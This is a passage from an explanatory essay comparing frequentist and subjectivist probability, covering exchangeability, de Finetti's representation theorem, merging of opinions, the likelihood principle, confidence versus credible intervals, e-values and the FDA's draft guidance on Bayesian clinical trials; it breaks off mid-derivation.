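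Neither rule settles the cube factory example, where the probability of a side of at most half a foot was 1/2 if we started from side length and 1/8 if we started from volume. Maximum entropy assigns 1/8 to each range whether we divide the possible side lengths or the possible volumes into eight equal ranges. Four of the length ranges lie below half a foot, but only one of the volume ranges corresponds to sides that short. The entropy is log 8 in both cases, so maximizing it doesn't tell us which division to use.

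Jaynes's further requirement, that people with the same knowledge should assign the same probabilities, is too strong here. Suppose we treat "a cube's side is between 0 and 1 foot" and "its face area is between 0 and 1 square foot" as equivalent states of knowledge. Then our credence that the side is at most 1/4 foot must equal our credence that the area is at most 1/4 square foot. But an area of at most 1/4 square foot means a side of at most 1/2 foot, so we can have no credence in sides between 1/4 and 1/2 foot. Repeating the argument with other numbers removes all credence from every size between 0 and 1 foot. To avoid this, we have to know something that distinguishes side from volume, such as whether the machine cuts edges to length or pours measured amounts of material.

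Physicists could not have worked out the probabilities of particle states by indifference alone. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. What is the probability that both are in the first state? If we count the four ways of assigning a state to each particle as equally probable, the answer is 1/4. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three equally probable cases and the answer is 1/3. If two particles can't share a state, the answer is 0. Photons follow the second rule and electrons the third, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no known particles follow the first.

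Some critics conclude that ignorant people should have no exact credence, and perhaps should have a range from 0 to 1 instead. This reflects how little is known about the cubes, but it doesn't help a buyer decide how much to bid for one in a sealed crate.

The frequentist has a similar problem with Mr. X, whose risk of death is one number among insured men and another among married insured men. In both problems, the answer depends on which description is used, and the axioms don't determine that choice. Unlike 1/2 and 1/8, though, each of the frequentist's alternatives is a count that anyone can check. A frequentist can also decline to give a probability until someone has measured some cubes, but that is no more useful to the buyer than a range from 0 to 1.

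More data, however, helps the subjectivist more than the frequentist. If someone measures 1,000 of the factory's cubes and finds that 300 have sides of at most half a foot, people who started from side length and people who started from volume will usually both move close to 0.3, provided they regard the order of the cubes as irrelevant and were not nearly certain of some other proportion at the start. But Mr. X cannot learn from more records whether to use the rate for insured men or the rate for married men, because more records only make both rates more precise.

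## How can a subjectivist explain why frequencies matter?

A European roulette wheel has 18 red pockets out of 37, so a £1 bet on red loses about 2.7p on average. Over a million such bets, the casino can expect to make about £27,000, give or take £1,000. Casinos and insurers stake their businesses on frequencies like these, which don't seem to depend on anyone's opinion. Subjectivists, who hold that a probability is only a degree of belief, have to explain why people should base their beliefs on frequencies.

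The subjectivist also has to make sense of unknown probabilities. An engineer might say that a bent coin's probability of heads is unknown, and toss the coin to find out. But de Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, wrote that probabilities express a person's own belief, which "cannot be unknown to oneself". So the engineer must be looking for something other than a probability.

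### Exchangeable credences

De Finetti's answer to both problems begins with exchangeability. A person's credences about a series of tosses are *exchangeable* if the credence in each sequence depends only on how many heads and tails it contains. Such a person gives the same credence to heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.

Exchangeable tosses need not be independent. Suppose a drawer holds two bent coins, one with a 0.3 probability of heads and the other with 0.7. Someone takes one out without knowing which it is, and has a credence of 1/2 in each. These are the probabilities for two tosses:

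| Result | With the 0.3 coin | With the 0.7 coin | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| heads, tails | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| tails, heads | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| tails, tails | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The credence in heads on the first toss is 0.29 + 0.21 = 0.5. After one head, the credence in a second is 0.29/0.5 = 0.58, because the head is evidence for the 0.7 coin. If the tosses were independent for this person, the credence would have stayed at 0.5. For a subjectivist, independence means that earlier tosses teach you nothing about later ones. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair and its tosses independent will still have a credence of 0.5 in heads after a thousand heads in a row.

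Each further head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the odds are about 30 to 1 and the credence in heads on the next toss is about 0.69. The person's credence has moved close to the observed frequency through Bayes' theorem, without any separate rule about frequencies.

Exchangeability also connects frequencies with single cases. Suppose a doctor knows that 30 of a group of 1,000 men have lung cancer, but not which ones, and has exchangeable credences about them. The doctor must then have the same credence for each man, and the 1,000 credences must add up to 30 because the doctor expects 30 cases. So the doctor's credence that any particular man has lung cancer is 0.03, the same number that a finite frequentist assigns to the group as a whole.

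An insurer who regards Mr. X as exchangeable with the other insured men, and expects a fraction of 0.011 of them to die, should have a credence of 0.011 that he will die. If the insurer learns that Mr. X smokes, it no longer regards him as exchangeable with the others. Choosing a reference class therefore means judging which people to treat as exchangeable.

### The representation theorem

The example of the two coins started from objective biases of 0.3 and 0.7. De Finetti's *representation theorem* lets us start from the credences alone. If a person's credences about an endless series of tosses are exchangeable, there is exactly one way to distribute a total weight of 1 over the numbers from 0 to 1 so that, for every particular string of h heads and t tails,

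credence in the string = ∫₀¹ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dμ(θ).

Here θ is a possible bias of the coin, and θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ is the probability of the string if the tosses are independent and each lands heads with probability θ. The integral averages this probability over all values of θ, weighted by the distribution μ. In the example, μ puts 1/2 on 0.3 and 1/2 on 0.7, so the credence in two heads is ½ × 0.3² + ½ × 0.7² = 0.29.

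*Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) describes exchangeable beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. A person with exchangeable beliefs about a coin's tosses reasons exactly as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias, with μ as the prior over that bias, even if they have never thought about biases.

Such a person is also certain that the relative frequency of heads has a limit. By the strong law, the frequency in each experiment in the mixture tends to that experiment's θ with probability 1. The person's credence that a limit exists is a weighted average of these probabilities, so it is also 1. The weight that μ gives to a range of numbers is the person's credence that the limit lies in that range. So a subjectivist can say that the engineer with the bent coin is trying to learn a limiting frequency.

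The strong law relies on countable additivity, which de Finetti rejected, but a finite result is enough for most purposes. Let c be the person's credence in heads followed by tails. If we compare the frequency of heads in the first n tosses with the frequency in a longer run of m tosses that includes them, the average squared gap that the person expects is

c × (1/n − 1/m).

Since tails followed by heads has the same credence, c cannot be more than 1/2. Anyone with exchangeable credences, whatever their other opinions, must therefore expect the frequency in the first 1,000 tosses to differ from the frequency in a million by no more than about 0.022 (the square root of the average squared gap). This explains why insurers consult their records. If they regard past and future customers as exchangeable, coherence requires them to expect similar frequencies in both groups.

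Unlike this result, the representation theorem can fail for a finite series. Suppose a hat holds one red card and one black card, and someone draws both. Red-black and black-red each have a credence of 1/2, so the credences are exchangeable, but two reds have a credence of 0. The formula can give 0 for two reds only if all the weight is on θ = 0, and then even a single red would have a credence of 0. With 500 cards of each colour, the credence that the first two are red is 0.24975, close to the 0.25 that the formula gives for θ = 1/2. So the theorem is approximately right for a few trials from a long series.

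### Doing without objective probability

De Finetti concluded that statisticians could replace "independent trials with a constant, unknown probability" with exchangeable credences. He had never understood what that phrase could mean to a frequentist, because the phrase refers to the probability of each trial, and frequentists assign probabilities only to the whole collective. For the subjectivist who tosses the coin from the drawer, the probability is neither unknown nor constant, since it changes from 0.5 to 0.58 after one toss.

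De Finetti took a similar view of natural laws, arguing in *Probabilism* that they keep all their practical value as guides to prediction even if it is meaningless to call them true. He was harsher about attempts to obtain probabilities without starting from anyone's beliefs, including frequency definitions and Cournot's principle. He compared these to attempts to build a perpetual motion machine, the same comparison von Mises had used against gambling systems.

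The theorem doesn't rule out objective probabilities, though, because its formula is the same whether or not one believes in them. The person with the drawer had exchangeable credences because they believed the drawer held two differently bent coins. Someone who believes in chances can likewise say that we disregard the order of any coin's tosses because we think each toss has the same unknown chance of heads. Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, combine exchangeable credences with physical laws that require random results, and derive the principle that credences should match known chances.

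The subjectivist's account of the engineer is also somewhat ironic, because it relies on a limiting frequency, which is exactly what hypothetical frequentists call a probability. De Finetti can avoid this by keeping to the finite result about gaps, but then the unknown bias is only a convenient approximation to the frequency in some very long run.

### When do different priors lead to agreement?

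Any distribution of weight μ is coherent. De Finetti did not think that ignorance required a uniform μ, since not knowing the temperature is different from believing that it is zero. People who start with different μ must therefore reach agreement through the data, and he noted that under mild conditions they do.

Suppose Ann gives each of the two coins in the drawer a credence of 1/2, while Ben gives the 0.3 coin 0.99. Their credences in heads on the first toss are 0.5 and about 0.30. After 20 heads in 30 tosses, both people's odds in favour of the 0.7 coin have grown by a factor of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. Ann's credence in heads on the next toss is now 0.70 and Ben's is 0.69.

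Suppose Ben gives a positive probability to every event to which Ann gives one. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that Ann must then be certain that the largest difference between their credences, over all events, will shrink to 0 as they see more data. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1994 that the condition on Ben's probabilities is also necessary, as Zaffora Blando explains in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*.

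The condition covers events that no finite record can settle. If Ann is certain that a coin is fair and Ben is certain that it lands heads a third of the time, both give every finite record of tosses a positive probability. But Ann is certain that the frequency of heads tends to 1/2 and Ben that it tends to 1/3, so no data will change either's mind. If Ben instead gives a credence of 1/4 to the coin being fair and 3/4 to it landing heads a third of the time, Ann is certain that he will come to agree with her. Ben gives this a probability of only 1/4, because if the frequency tends to 1/3, Ann won't change her mind.

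People can also come to agree about each next toss while disagreeing about the limiting frequency. Suppose Ann spreads her credence evenly over all biases, and Ben does the same but reserves 1% for a bias of exactly 1/2. If the coin behaves like a fair one, both will approach a credence of 0.5 in heads on the next toss. But Ann's credence that the limiting frequency is exactly 1/2 will stay at 0, while Ben's will approach 1. A casino or an insurer needs only agreement about the next outcome.

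Zaffora Blando connects agreement with randomness by using each person's prior for the probabilities in Martin-Löf's definition. A sequence can therefore be random for one person and not for another. She shows that if an algorithm can calculate both priors, and every sequence that is random for Ann is also random for Ben, then Ann can be certain that Ben's credences will merge with hers.

To prove this, suppose Ben gives probability 0 to an event that Ann gives a probability above 10%. For every k, an algorithm can then find a list of opening strings whose total probability is less than 2⁻ᵏ for Ben but more than 10% for Ann. These lists can be used to build a Martin-Löf test for Ben's prior, and Ann gives at least a 10% probability to the sequences that fail it. Since she gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that are random for her, at least one of them fails the test and is not random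 for Ben. This contradicts the assumption. Ben must therefore give a positive probability to every event to which Ann does, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies.

Random sequences obey statistical laws such as the law of large numbers, so people who agree about which sequences are random share expectations about long-run regularities. Zaffora Blando found that agreement about a much weaker notion of randomness, which doesn't even require frequencies to have the right limit, is not enough. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, later characterised Martin-Löf randomness itself by how predictions of the next outcome merge. The gaps between the predictions, suitably measured, must have a finite sum.

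None of these theorems limits how many tosses it can take for opinions to converge. If Ben is tossing the 0.7 coin but his initial credence that it is the 0.7 coin is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, he will typically need about 680 tosses to consider the two coins equally likely. With an initial credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, he will need about 6.8 million. However long the record of tosses, a coherent person with an open mind can still disagree with it.

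### Certain of success

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, accepts that a person who gives some credence to every range of biases for an ordinary coin will, with probability 1, converge on its true bias, whatever that is. This can fail when there are infinitely many possible outcomes instead of two. David Freedman showed in the 1960s that, in such cases, a prior can give some credence to every region of hypotheses and still lead a person towards a particular false one.

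Belot's main objection is that coherent people have to be certain of success even when the problem is very hard. Suppose someone sees an endless sequence of heads and tails, one term at a time, and has to judge whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats a fixed block forever. They have a credence of 1/2 that it comes from a fair coin and divide the other 1/2 among all the periodic sequences. A trickster can keep them changing their mind:

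1. Repeat a block until their credence in "periodic" rises above 1/2. Each new term halves the probability that a fair coin would have produced the record, but the matching periodic sequence loses nothing.
2. Add an irregular stretch until the credence falls below 1/2.
3. Treat the whole record so far as a new block and start again.

The resulting sequence makes this person change their mind infinitely often. Such sequences are typical in a topological sense. Imagine that two players take turns extending the record by as many terms as they like. Topologists call a property typical if the second player can always guarantee it, whatever the first player does. Here the second player can always force the person to change their mind infinitely often. Yet the person gives probability 0 to the set of all such sequences. Belot concludes that Bayesians are forbidden "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

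"Typical" in this sense doesn't mean "probable". On each turn, the second player could also add enough heads to bring their frequency above 0.9, and then enough tails to bring it below 0.1. A typical sequence therefore has no limiting frequency, so frequentists who expect frequencies to settle are also wrong about typical sequences. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problems in which Bayesian success is typical in this sense, but also proves that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it is not.

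Huttegger replies that when the question is only about observations, convergence looks like a minimal requirement for learning from experience, because in the limit every observation will have been made. But nobody reaches the limit, and the trickster's victim gives the wrong answer infinitely often along the way. Belot also needs only the claim that a sensible person might give failure a probability of one in a million, which coherence with countable additivity forbids. De Finetti could allow it, but he would then lose the general guarantee of agreement as well. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) describes an even worse failure, in which a person's credences approach certainty in a falsehood and the person can't tell this from learning the truth.

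Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of snow every day and learns each evening whether it snowed. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that any coherent forecaster must also be certain that their forecasts will match the frequencies in the long run. For example, on the days when they put snow at 0.5 or more, they must expect the gap between their average forecast and the proportion of snowy days to shrink towards zero. But if it snows on exactly the days when the forecast is below 0.5, it never snows on the days when the forecaster thought it likely. So coherent people must expect frequencies to match their credences, even though the frequencies may not.

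### When the order matters

Exchangeability can be the wrong assumption. Suppose a machine has made 1,000 bolts, with 10 defects among the first 900 and 40 among the last 100, because a part is wearing out. Someone who began with exchangeable credences and no strong opinion about the defect rate will have a credence of about 0.05 that the next bolt is defective, because 50 of the 1,000 were, although the recent rate is 0.4. Under their own credences, the probability that at least 40 of the 50 defects would fall in the last 100 bolts is less than 1 in 10³³. But they can't come to suspect wear even from a pattern this improbable, because their credences about the next bolt depend only on the totals.

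Barrett and Chen call exchangeability a revisable assumption. Other evidence, such as the sight of the worn part, can overturn it, but the results alone can't if the person's credences were completely exchangeable at the start. The subjectivist's best reply is that the person shouldn't have started with such credences. Someone who had reserved even 1% of their credence for wear would have noticed it long before the thousandth bolt. They could also have used a weaker assumption, such as that bolts made in the same week are exchangeable with one another but not with those from other weeks.

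A subjectivist can add that a frequentist who treated the bolts as independent and identically distributed would have made the same mistake, and that frequentists also have to decide when to drop that assumption. The repeated coin flips that Bartoš and colleagues studied are a problem for both accounts, because the bias faded with practice.

Subjectivists often accept David Hume's conclusion that no argument can justify predictions about the future without assuming something about it. *Patterns and Probabilities* (Zaffora Blando, 2020) quotes Savage, who thought it "not a paradox but a truism" that all his beliefs were only personal opinions. Colin Howson drew the more constructive lesson that a sound prediction needs at least one assumption besides the data, and that probability theory shows what follows from it.

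This is a fair answer to the demand for a guarantee, which frequentists can't provide either without something like Cournot's principle. But it explains only why the casino owner *expects* to make about £27,000 on a million bets, not why casinos regularly do make that much. To explain that, a subjectivist can point to physical facts about the wheel's shape and the way it spins. Exchangeability doesn't settle whether those facts amount to an objective probability.

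## How does the choice change what is asked of data?

Someone can estimate *g*, the strength of gravity, by timing a falling feather. Frequentists and subjectivists both assign probabilities to the timings, which vary because of measurement errors. But *g* is the same for every drop, so only a subjectivist can assign a probability to "*g* is above 9.8", as Delaunoy (2024) explains in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*.

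So frequentists ask how often a procedure for drawing conclusions from such timings would lead to a false one, whereas subjectivists ask how credible the hypothesis is now, given these timings and everything else they know.

The most common frequentist tool is the *p-value*. *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder et al., 2026), a primer for physicists, defines it as the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and warns that it is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who rejects a hypothesis whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

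Because they ask different questions, the two schools worry about different things:

| | Frequentist | Subjectivist |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling plan | Affects the error rate, so it has to be known | Makes no difference once the data are in, unless the choice of plan is itself evidence |
| Number of tests | Each test is another opportunity for error | Other tests matter only if they bear on the hypothesis |
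| Prior | Plays no part | Affects the answer, so the analyst should try several |
| Other evidence | Can wait for a separate analysis | Has to go into the prior or the data |
| Intervals | Should have the stated coverage | Should have the stated posterior probability |

If someone tests 20 true hypotheses independently and rejects each with probability 0.05, the probability of at least one false rejection is 64%. A frequentist might therefore require a p-value of at most 0.0025 in each test. A subjectivist sees no reason why testing 19 unrelated drugs should weaken the evidence for the twentieth. But if a company publishes only the best of its 20 results, a subjectivist also has to account for that selection, because it is part of the evidence.

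### Nine heads and three tails

Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads. They toss it 12 times and get 9 heads and 3 tails, the last toss being a tail. The p-value for the hypothesis that the coin is fair depends on when they meant to stop.

If they planned 12 tosses, the results at least as extreme are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads. These make up 299 of the 4,096 equally probable sequences, so the p-value is 0.073. If they planned to stop at the third tail, the results at least as extreme are those in which the third tail comes on toss 12 or later. In these cases the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, which is true of 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.033. With a limit of 0.05, the coin fails the test only under the second plan, although the tosses came out the same under both.

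For a Bayesian, the plan makes no difference. If the coin's bias is θ, the probability of this exact sequence is θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under either plan. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the coin favours tails is about 0.046. That probability depends on the prior, and someone who had already seen the coin land 49 heads and 49 tails would put it at about 0.28.

Frequentists have a good reason to ask about the experimenter's plan, though it seems odd that a private intention should affect what we can learn about the coin from the tosses. If the experimenter had no plan, or would have stopped whenever lunch was ready, it isn't clear which p-value to calculate. *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (Mayo, 2014) gives an example of why the plan matters. An experimenter measures a quantity whose true value is 0 and keeps taking readings until their average is 1.96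 standard errors from 0. In a sample of fixed size, that average would give a p-value of 0.05. But an experimenter who checks after every reading has about a 37% chance of stopping by the hundredth, and with probability 1 will eventually find "significant" evidence against a true hypothesis.

Bayesians reply that this is a fault of significance tests. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 that a coin is fair and 1/2 that it lands heads with probability 0.75. Each head multiplies the odds against the fair coin by 1.5, and each tail halves them. If the coin is fair, the probability that these odds *ever* reach 20 to 1 is at most 1/20, so nobody can reliably mislead this person by choosing when to stop. In Mayo's example, someone who starts with a positive credence that the true mean is exactly 0 may even find that the "significant" average supports that hypothesis, a conflict called Lindley's paradox.

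This defence doesn't work for a flat prior, which gives no credence to the value being exactly 0. With such a prior, the experimenter's stopping rule is certain to produce a 95% interval that excludes the true value. A subjectivist who really considers 0 impossible has no reason to object, but many people use flat priors only for convenience. Those people have as much reason as a frequentist to ask when the experimenter planned to stop.

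### The likelihood principle

The *likelihood function* is the probability of the observed data, considered as a function of the unknown quantity. For the coin, it is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if the plan was 12 tosses and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if the plan was to stop at the third tail, because 220 different sequences give those totals under the first plan and 55 under the second. The first function is four times the second for every θ. According to the *likelihood principle*, two results with proportional likelihood functions for the same unknown quantity are equally good evidence about it.

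Bayesian posteriors satisfy the principle if the prior is the same, because the factor of four cancels out in Bayes' theorem. P-values violate it because they also depend on results that might have occurred but didn't. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) notes that the principle makes a procedure's behaviour in repeated sampling irrelevant. The principle takes the statistical model for granted, so, as Mayo points out, it doesn't stop anyone from checking whether the model fits.

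In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two principles that many frequentists find plausible. According to the *sufficiency principle*, two results of one experiment are equally good evidence if the difference between them carries no information about the unknown quantity. According to the *conditionality principle*, if chance decides which of two experiments to run, the evidence is the same as if the chosen experiment had been the only one available. Bjørnstad (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, defends the argument with the same two sampling plans:

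1. Imagine that a separate, fair coin decides which plan to follow. Two possible results of this larger experiment are "12 tosses planned, 9 heads" and "stop at the third tail, 9 heads".
2. If we learn only that one of these two results occurred, the probability that it was the first is 220/275, or 0.8, whatever the value of θ. Learning which of them it was therefore tells us nothing about θ. By the sufficiency principle, they are equally good evidence.
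3. By the conditionality principle, each result is as good as the same result from its own plan, with no separate coin involved. So 9 heads are equally good evidence under both plans.

Mayo objects that steps 2 and 3 treat the data in incompatible ways. A frequentist who regards the two results as equivalent in the larger experiment has to average over the plans, which gives a p-value of about 0.053 for both. But under the conditionality principle, as Mayo reads it, we must not average once we know which plan was followed, so the p-value is 0.073 or 0.033, depending on the plan. A frequentist can accept each principle and still deny that results with these two p-values are equivalent as evidence.

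A second reply to Mayo, also called *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), argues that she confuses Birnbaum's principle with a weaker one from David Cox. Cox's principle is that we should use the experiment that was actually run, whereas Birnbaum's is that two pieces of evidence are equal. In a 1975 passage that Mayo quotes, Birnbaum himself blamed his "unqualified equivalence formulation" for leading to "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

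The theorem is no longer in doubt for models with finitely many possible results and parameter values, because Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026) verified it with the proof checker Lean in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*. Their version also shows that the conditionality principle is enough without the sufficiency principle, since a chain of four conditionality steps can connect any two results with proportional likelihoods. They add that whether conditionality should be stated as an equality is still an open question.

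So Mayo has given frequentists a reason to reject one of the premises of Birnbaum's theorem, though she hasn't refuted the theorem itself. They can agree that we should analyse the experiment that was run without agreeing that the larger experiment provides equal evidence. Subjectivists don't need Birnbaum's argument. For them, a form of the likelihood principle follows from conditional probability, as noted in another comment on Mayo's paper (2014).

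### Two readings and an interval

A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure with 95% coverage, meaning that its intervals contain the true value 95% of the time over repeated use. A 95% *credible interval* contains the true value with a posterior probability of 95%. People often read a confidence interval as if it were a credible interval, and a simple example shows how much the two can differ.

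Suppose an instrument's readings are spread evenly within 0.5 of the true value. We take two independent readings and use the span between them as our interval. It contains the true value when one reading is too low and the other too high, which happens half the time, so it is a 50% confidence interval.

If the readings are 3.0 and 3.7, however, the interval is certain to contain the true value, because two readings on the same side of the true value can't be more than 0.5 apart. If the readings are 3.20 and 3.21, the true value could be anywhere from 2.71 to 3.70. With a flat prior, all values in that range are equally credible, so the posterior probability that the true value lies between the readings is 0.01/0.99, or about 1%. For readings a distance d apart, the probability is d/(1 − d) if d is at most 0.5, and 1 if d is larger.

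The 50% still correctly describes the procedure. About a quarter of all pairs are more than 0.5 apart, and their intervals always contain the true value. The intervals from the other three quarters contain it a third of the time on average, so the overall rate is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. But someone who has read 3.20 and 3.21 would be foolish to bet at even odds that the true value lies between them.

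Frequentists can reply that we should calculate coverage only over pairs that resemble ours in relevant ways. We can't learn where the true value is from the distance d between the readings, because the distribution of d is the same for every true value, but we can learn how precise the pair is. Among pairs that are 0.01 apart, the interval contains the true value about 1% of the time. A flat prior gives the same answer, but this calculation doesn't need a prior. To get an interval that contains the true value for 50% of such pairs, we can take the midpoint of the readings plus or minus (1 − d)/4, which here gives about 2.96 to 3.45.

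Cox had argued for this kind of conditioning in 1958 with an example. A coin toss decides which of two instruments we use to test whether a quantity is 0. One instrument's readings have a standard deviation of 1, and the other's have a standard deviation of 1,000. If the cruder instrument gives a reading of 2,000, the two-sided p-value for that instrument is about 0.046. If the quantity were 0, the precise instrument would almost never give a reading that far from 0, so averaging over both instruments halves the p-value to about 0.023. The evidence then looks stronger only because we might have used the other instrument. Cox thought this possibility was irrelevant once we know which instrument gave the reading.

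This is a convincing reply, but it doesn't always determine what to condition on. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota describe an experiment with two digits, each of which is 0 half the time under both of the hypotheses being compared. Either digit alone is therefore uninformative and seems suitable for conditioning, yet the two together are informative. We can't condition on both, because then nothing would be left to vary. In their example, it doesn't matter which digit we choose, but it does if we change the numbers slightly:

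| Digits | Probability under hypothesis A | Probability under hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 01 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Under both hypotheses, the first digit is now 0 with probability 0.5 and the second is 0 with probability 0.4. Suppose the result is 00. If we condition on the first digit, the p-value for hypothesis A is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If we condition on the second, it is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. This is another form of the reference class problem, since each digit puts the result in a different group of repetitions. A Bayesian needs a prior for A and B but doesn't have to choose between the digits, because 00 is three times as probable under B as under A whichever digit we condition on.

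### Stopping at any time

Frequentists can also use *e-values* to stop collecting data whenever they like without losing their guarantees. An e-value is calculated from the data, is never negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the e-value reaches 20 is therefore at most 1/20, since otherwise its expected value would be above 1.

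One example is the capital of a gambler like the sceptic in Vovk and Shafer's game, who starts with £1. The gambler could always stop on reaching £20, so the probability of *ever* reaching it is also at most 1/20. An experimenter who updates the e-value in this way can therefore look at it after every toss and stop at any point. An e-value designed for a single look at the end doesn't guarantee this bound under repeated looks.

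Suppose the gambler stakes half their capital on heads at every toss. After 9 heads and 3 tails, the £1 has become 1.5⁹ × 0.5³, or about £4.80, whichever plan the experimenter was following. This isn't enough to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair at the 5% level, but the experimenter can keep tossing. If three quarters of the tosses are still heads after 24 tosses, the e-value will be about 23, which is enough. With a fixed plan of 16 tosses, 12 heads would already have given a p-value of 0.038, so an experimenter who wants to be free to stop at any time needs more tosses.

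The gambler has to choose the stakes in advance, and this choice resembles a prior. Staking half the capital on heads is the best strategy if the coin's probability of heads is 0.75. A gambler who instead divides the £1 evenly among strategies for every bias from 0 to 1 has only £1.43 after the same 12 tosses. Unsuitable stakes only make it harder to reject a false hypothesis, whereas an unsuitable prior can make a Bayesian's posterior misleading.

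*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) places e-values between the two sides of the dispute over Birnbaum's theorem. The likelihood ratio of two exact hypotheses is an e-value, and it has the largest expected logarithm of any e-value if the alternative is true. But e-values are defined by the limit on their expected value, so using them doesn't commit anyone to the likelihood principle. Ramdas and Wang set out the theory at length in 2025, and statisticians are still working out how e-values compare with p-values and Bayes factors as measures of evidence.

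### Guarantees and direct answers

The practical case for frequentist methods is that their guarantees hold whatever the true parameter value is, provided the model is right. Gelman (2008), a Bayesian himself, presents this case in the voice of an imaginary critic in *Objections to Bayesian statistics*. The critic wants confidence intervals that have "their advertised confidence coverage" and asks why anyone should believe another person's subjective prior.

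Suppose the person who had seen 49 heads and 49 tails had only imagined those tosses, and the coin's true probability of heads is 0.75. After 12 more tosses, their 95% credible interval will never contain 0.75, even if all 12 are heads. The intervals' 95% success rate is an average over the biases that this prior makes credible, and it doesn't hold for this particular coin.

The case for Bayesian methods is that they answer the question people usually ask. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. Each useless drug has a 2.5% probability of passing, and each effective one 80%. About 80 effective drugs and 22 or 23 useless ones will pass, so about 22% of the approved drugs don't work. If only 10 of the 1,000 drugs work, about 8 effective and 25 useless ones will pass, so about 76% of the approved drugs don't work. A useless drug has the same 2.5% probability of passing in both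 cases, but a patient wants to know how likely an approved drug is to work. To calculate that, we need to know or assume how many of the tested drugs work.

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draws the same distinction. A frequentist calculates the probability of a false positive among treatments that don't work, while a Bayesian calculates it among trials that ended with a positive conclusion. In frequentist trials, the FDA almost always requires the frequentist probability to be at most 0.025 across all the main comparisons. An e-value of 40 would meet that limit for a single comparison, though the draft doesn't list e-values among its criteria for Bayesian trials.

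For a Bayesian trial, the usual criterion has the form Pr(d > a) > c. Here d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c is the posterior probability required for success. The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c:

- The sponsor can set them so that the trial still has a false positive rate of at most 0.025 for useless treatments.
- If the prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, the sponsor and the FDA can take the posterior at face value. A 0.98 probability that the drug works then means a 0.02 probability that it doesn't, and they decide whether that is small enough.
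- They can weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against that of rejecting a good one.

The first option makes the decision depend on the sampling plan again. In a simple trial with a flat prior and one analysis at the end, a c of 0.975 gives the required error rate. If the sponsor may stop at any of five evenly spaced analyses and uses the same c at each, c has to rise to about 0.992. A posterior probability of 0.98 would then be a success in the first trial and a failure in the second, even with identical data, so the decision violates the likelihood principle although the posterior obeys it.

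The second option matters most when a sponsor wants to use results from an earlier trial. Suppose that trial was the same size and found an effect of two standard errors, and the sponsor uses this result as the prior at full weight. With c at 0.975, the new trial needs an effect of only about 0.8 standard errors to succeed, and a useless drug would achieve that 22% of the time. A frequentist who considers only the new trial will find this unacceptable. A Bayesian can reply that a useless drug would have done so well in the earlier trial only about 2% of the time. The reply is sound if the sponsor reports all the earlier trials, but not if it picked the best of 20, which is presumably one reason the FDA asks for a systematic and transparent account of how the prior was constructed.

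The FDA has already accepted this kind of borrowing. The main analysis for Rebyota, a treatment approved in 2022 to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections, included data from an earlier trial. The agency says Bayesian methods may be especially valuable for rare and childhood diseases, which have few patients to recruit. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) stresses that sponsors still have to justify their priors and success criteria, and show in advance how the trial is likely to perform.

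The guidance is not binding. The FDA took comments on the draft until 13 March 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. In the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, Witold (2026) was disappointed that the first approach the draft describes is calibration to the frequentist error rate. He welcomed the option of weighing the harms of wrong decisions, but thought the draft's single paragraph on it was too little for anyone to build a trial around. European sponsors may have to wait longer for advice, since a commenter on the post reported that the European Medicines Agency plans to finish its own paper on Bayesian trials in June 2028.

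## When do the two schools predict different things?

Frequentists and subjectivists differ most when there is little data. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin three times and gets three heads. The relative frequency of heads is 1, and anyone who used it to predict the fourth toss would be certain of heads. A subjectivist who began with a uniform prior, giving equal credence to every possible bias, would have a credence of 4/5 in heads on the fourth toss.

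We can derive the 4/5 by replacing the coin with balls that land at random on a line one metre long:

1. The first ball fixes the bias. If it lands 0.7 metres from the left end, the bias is 0.7. It is equally likely to land anywhere, which corresponds to the uniform prior.
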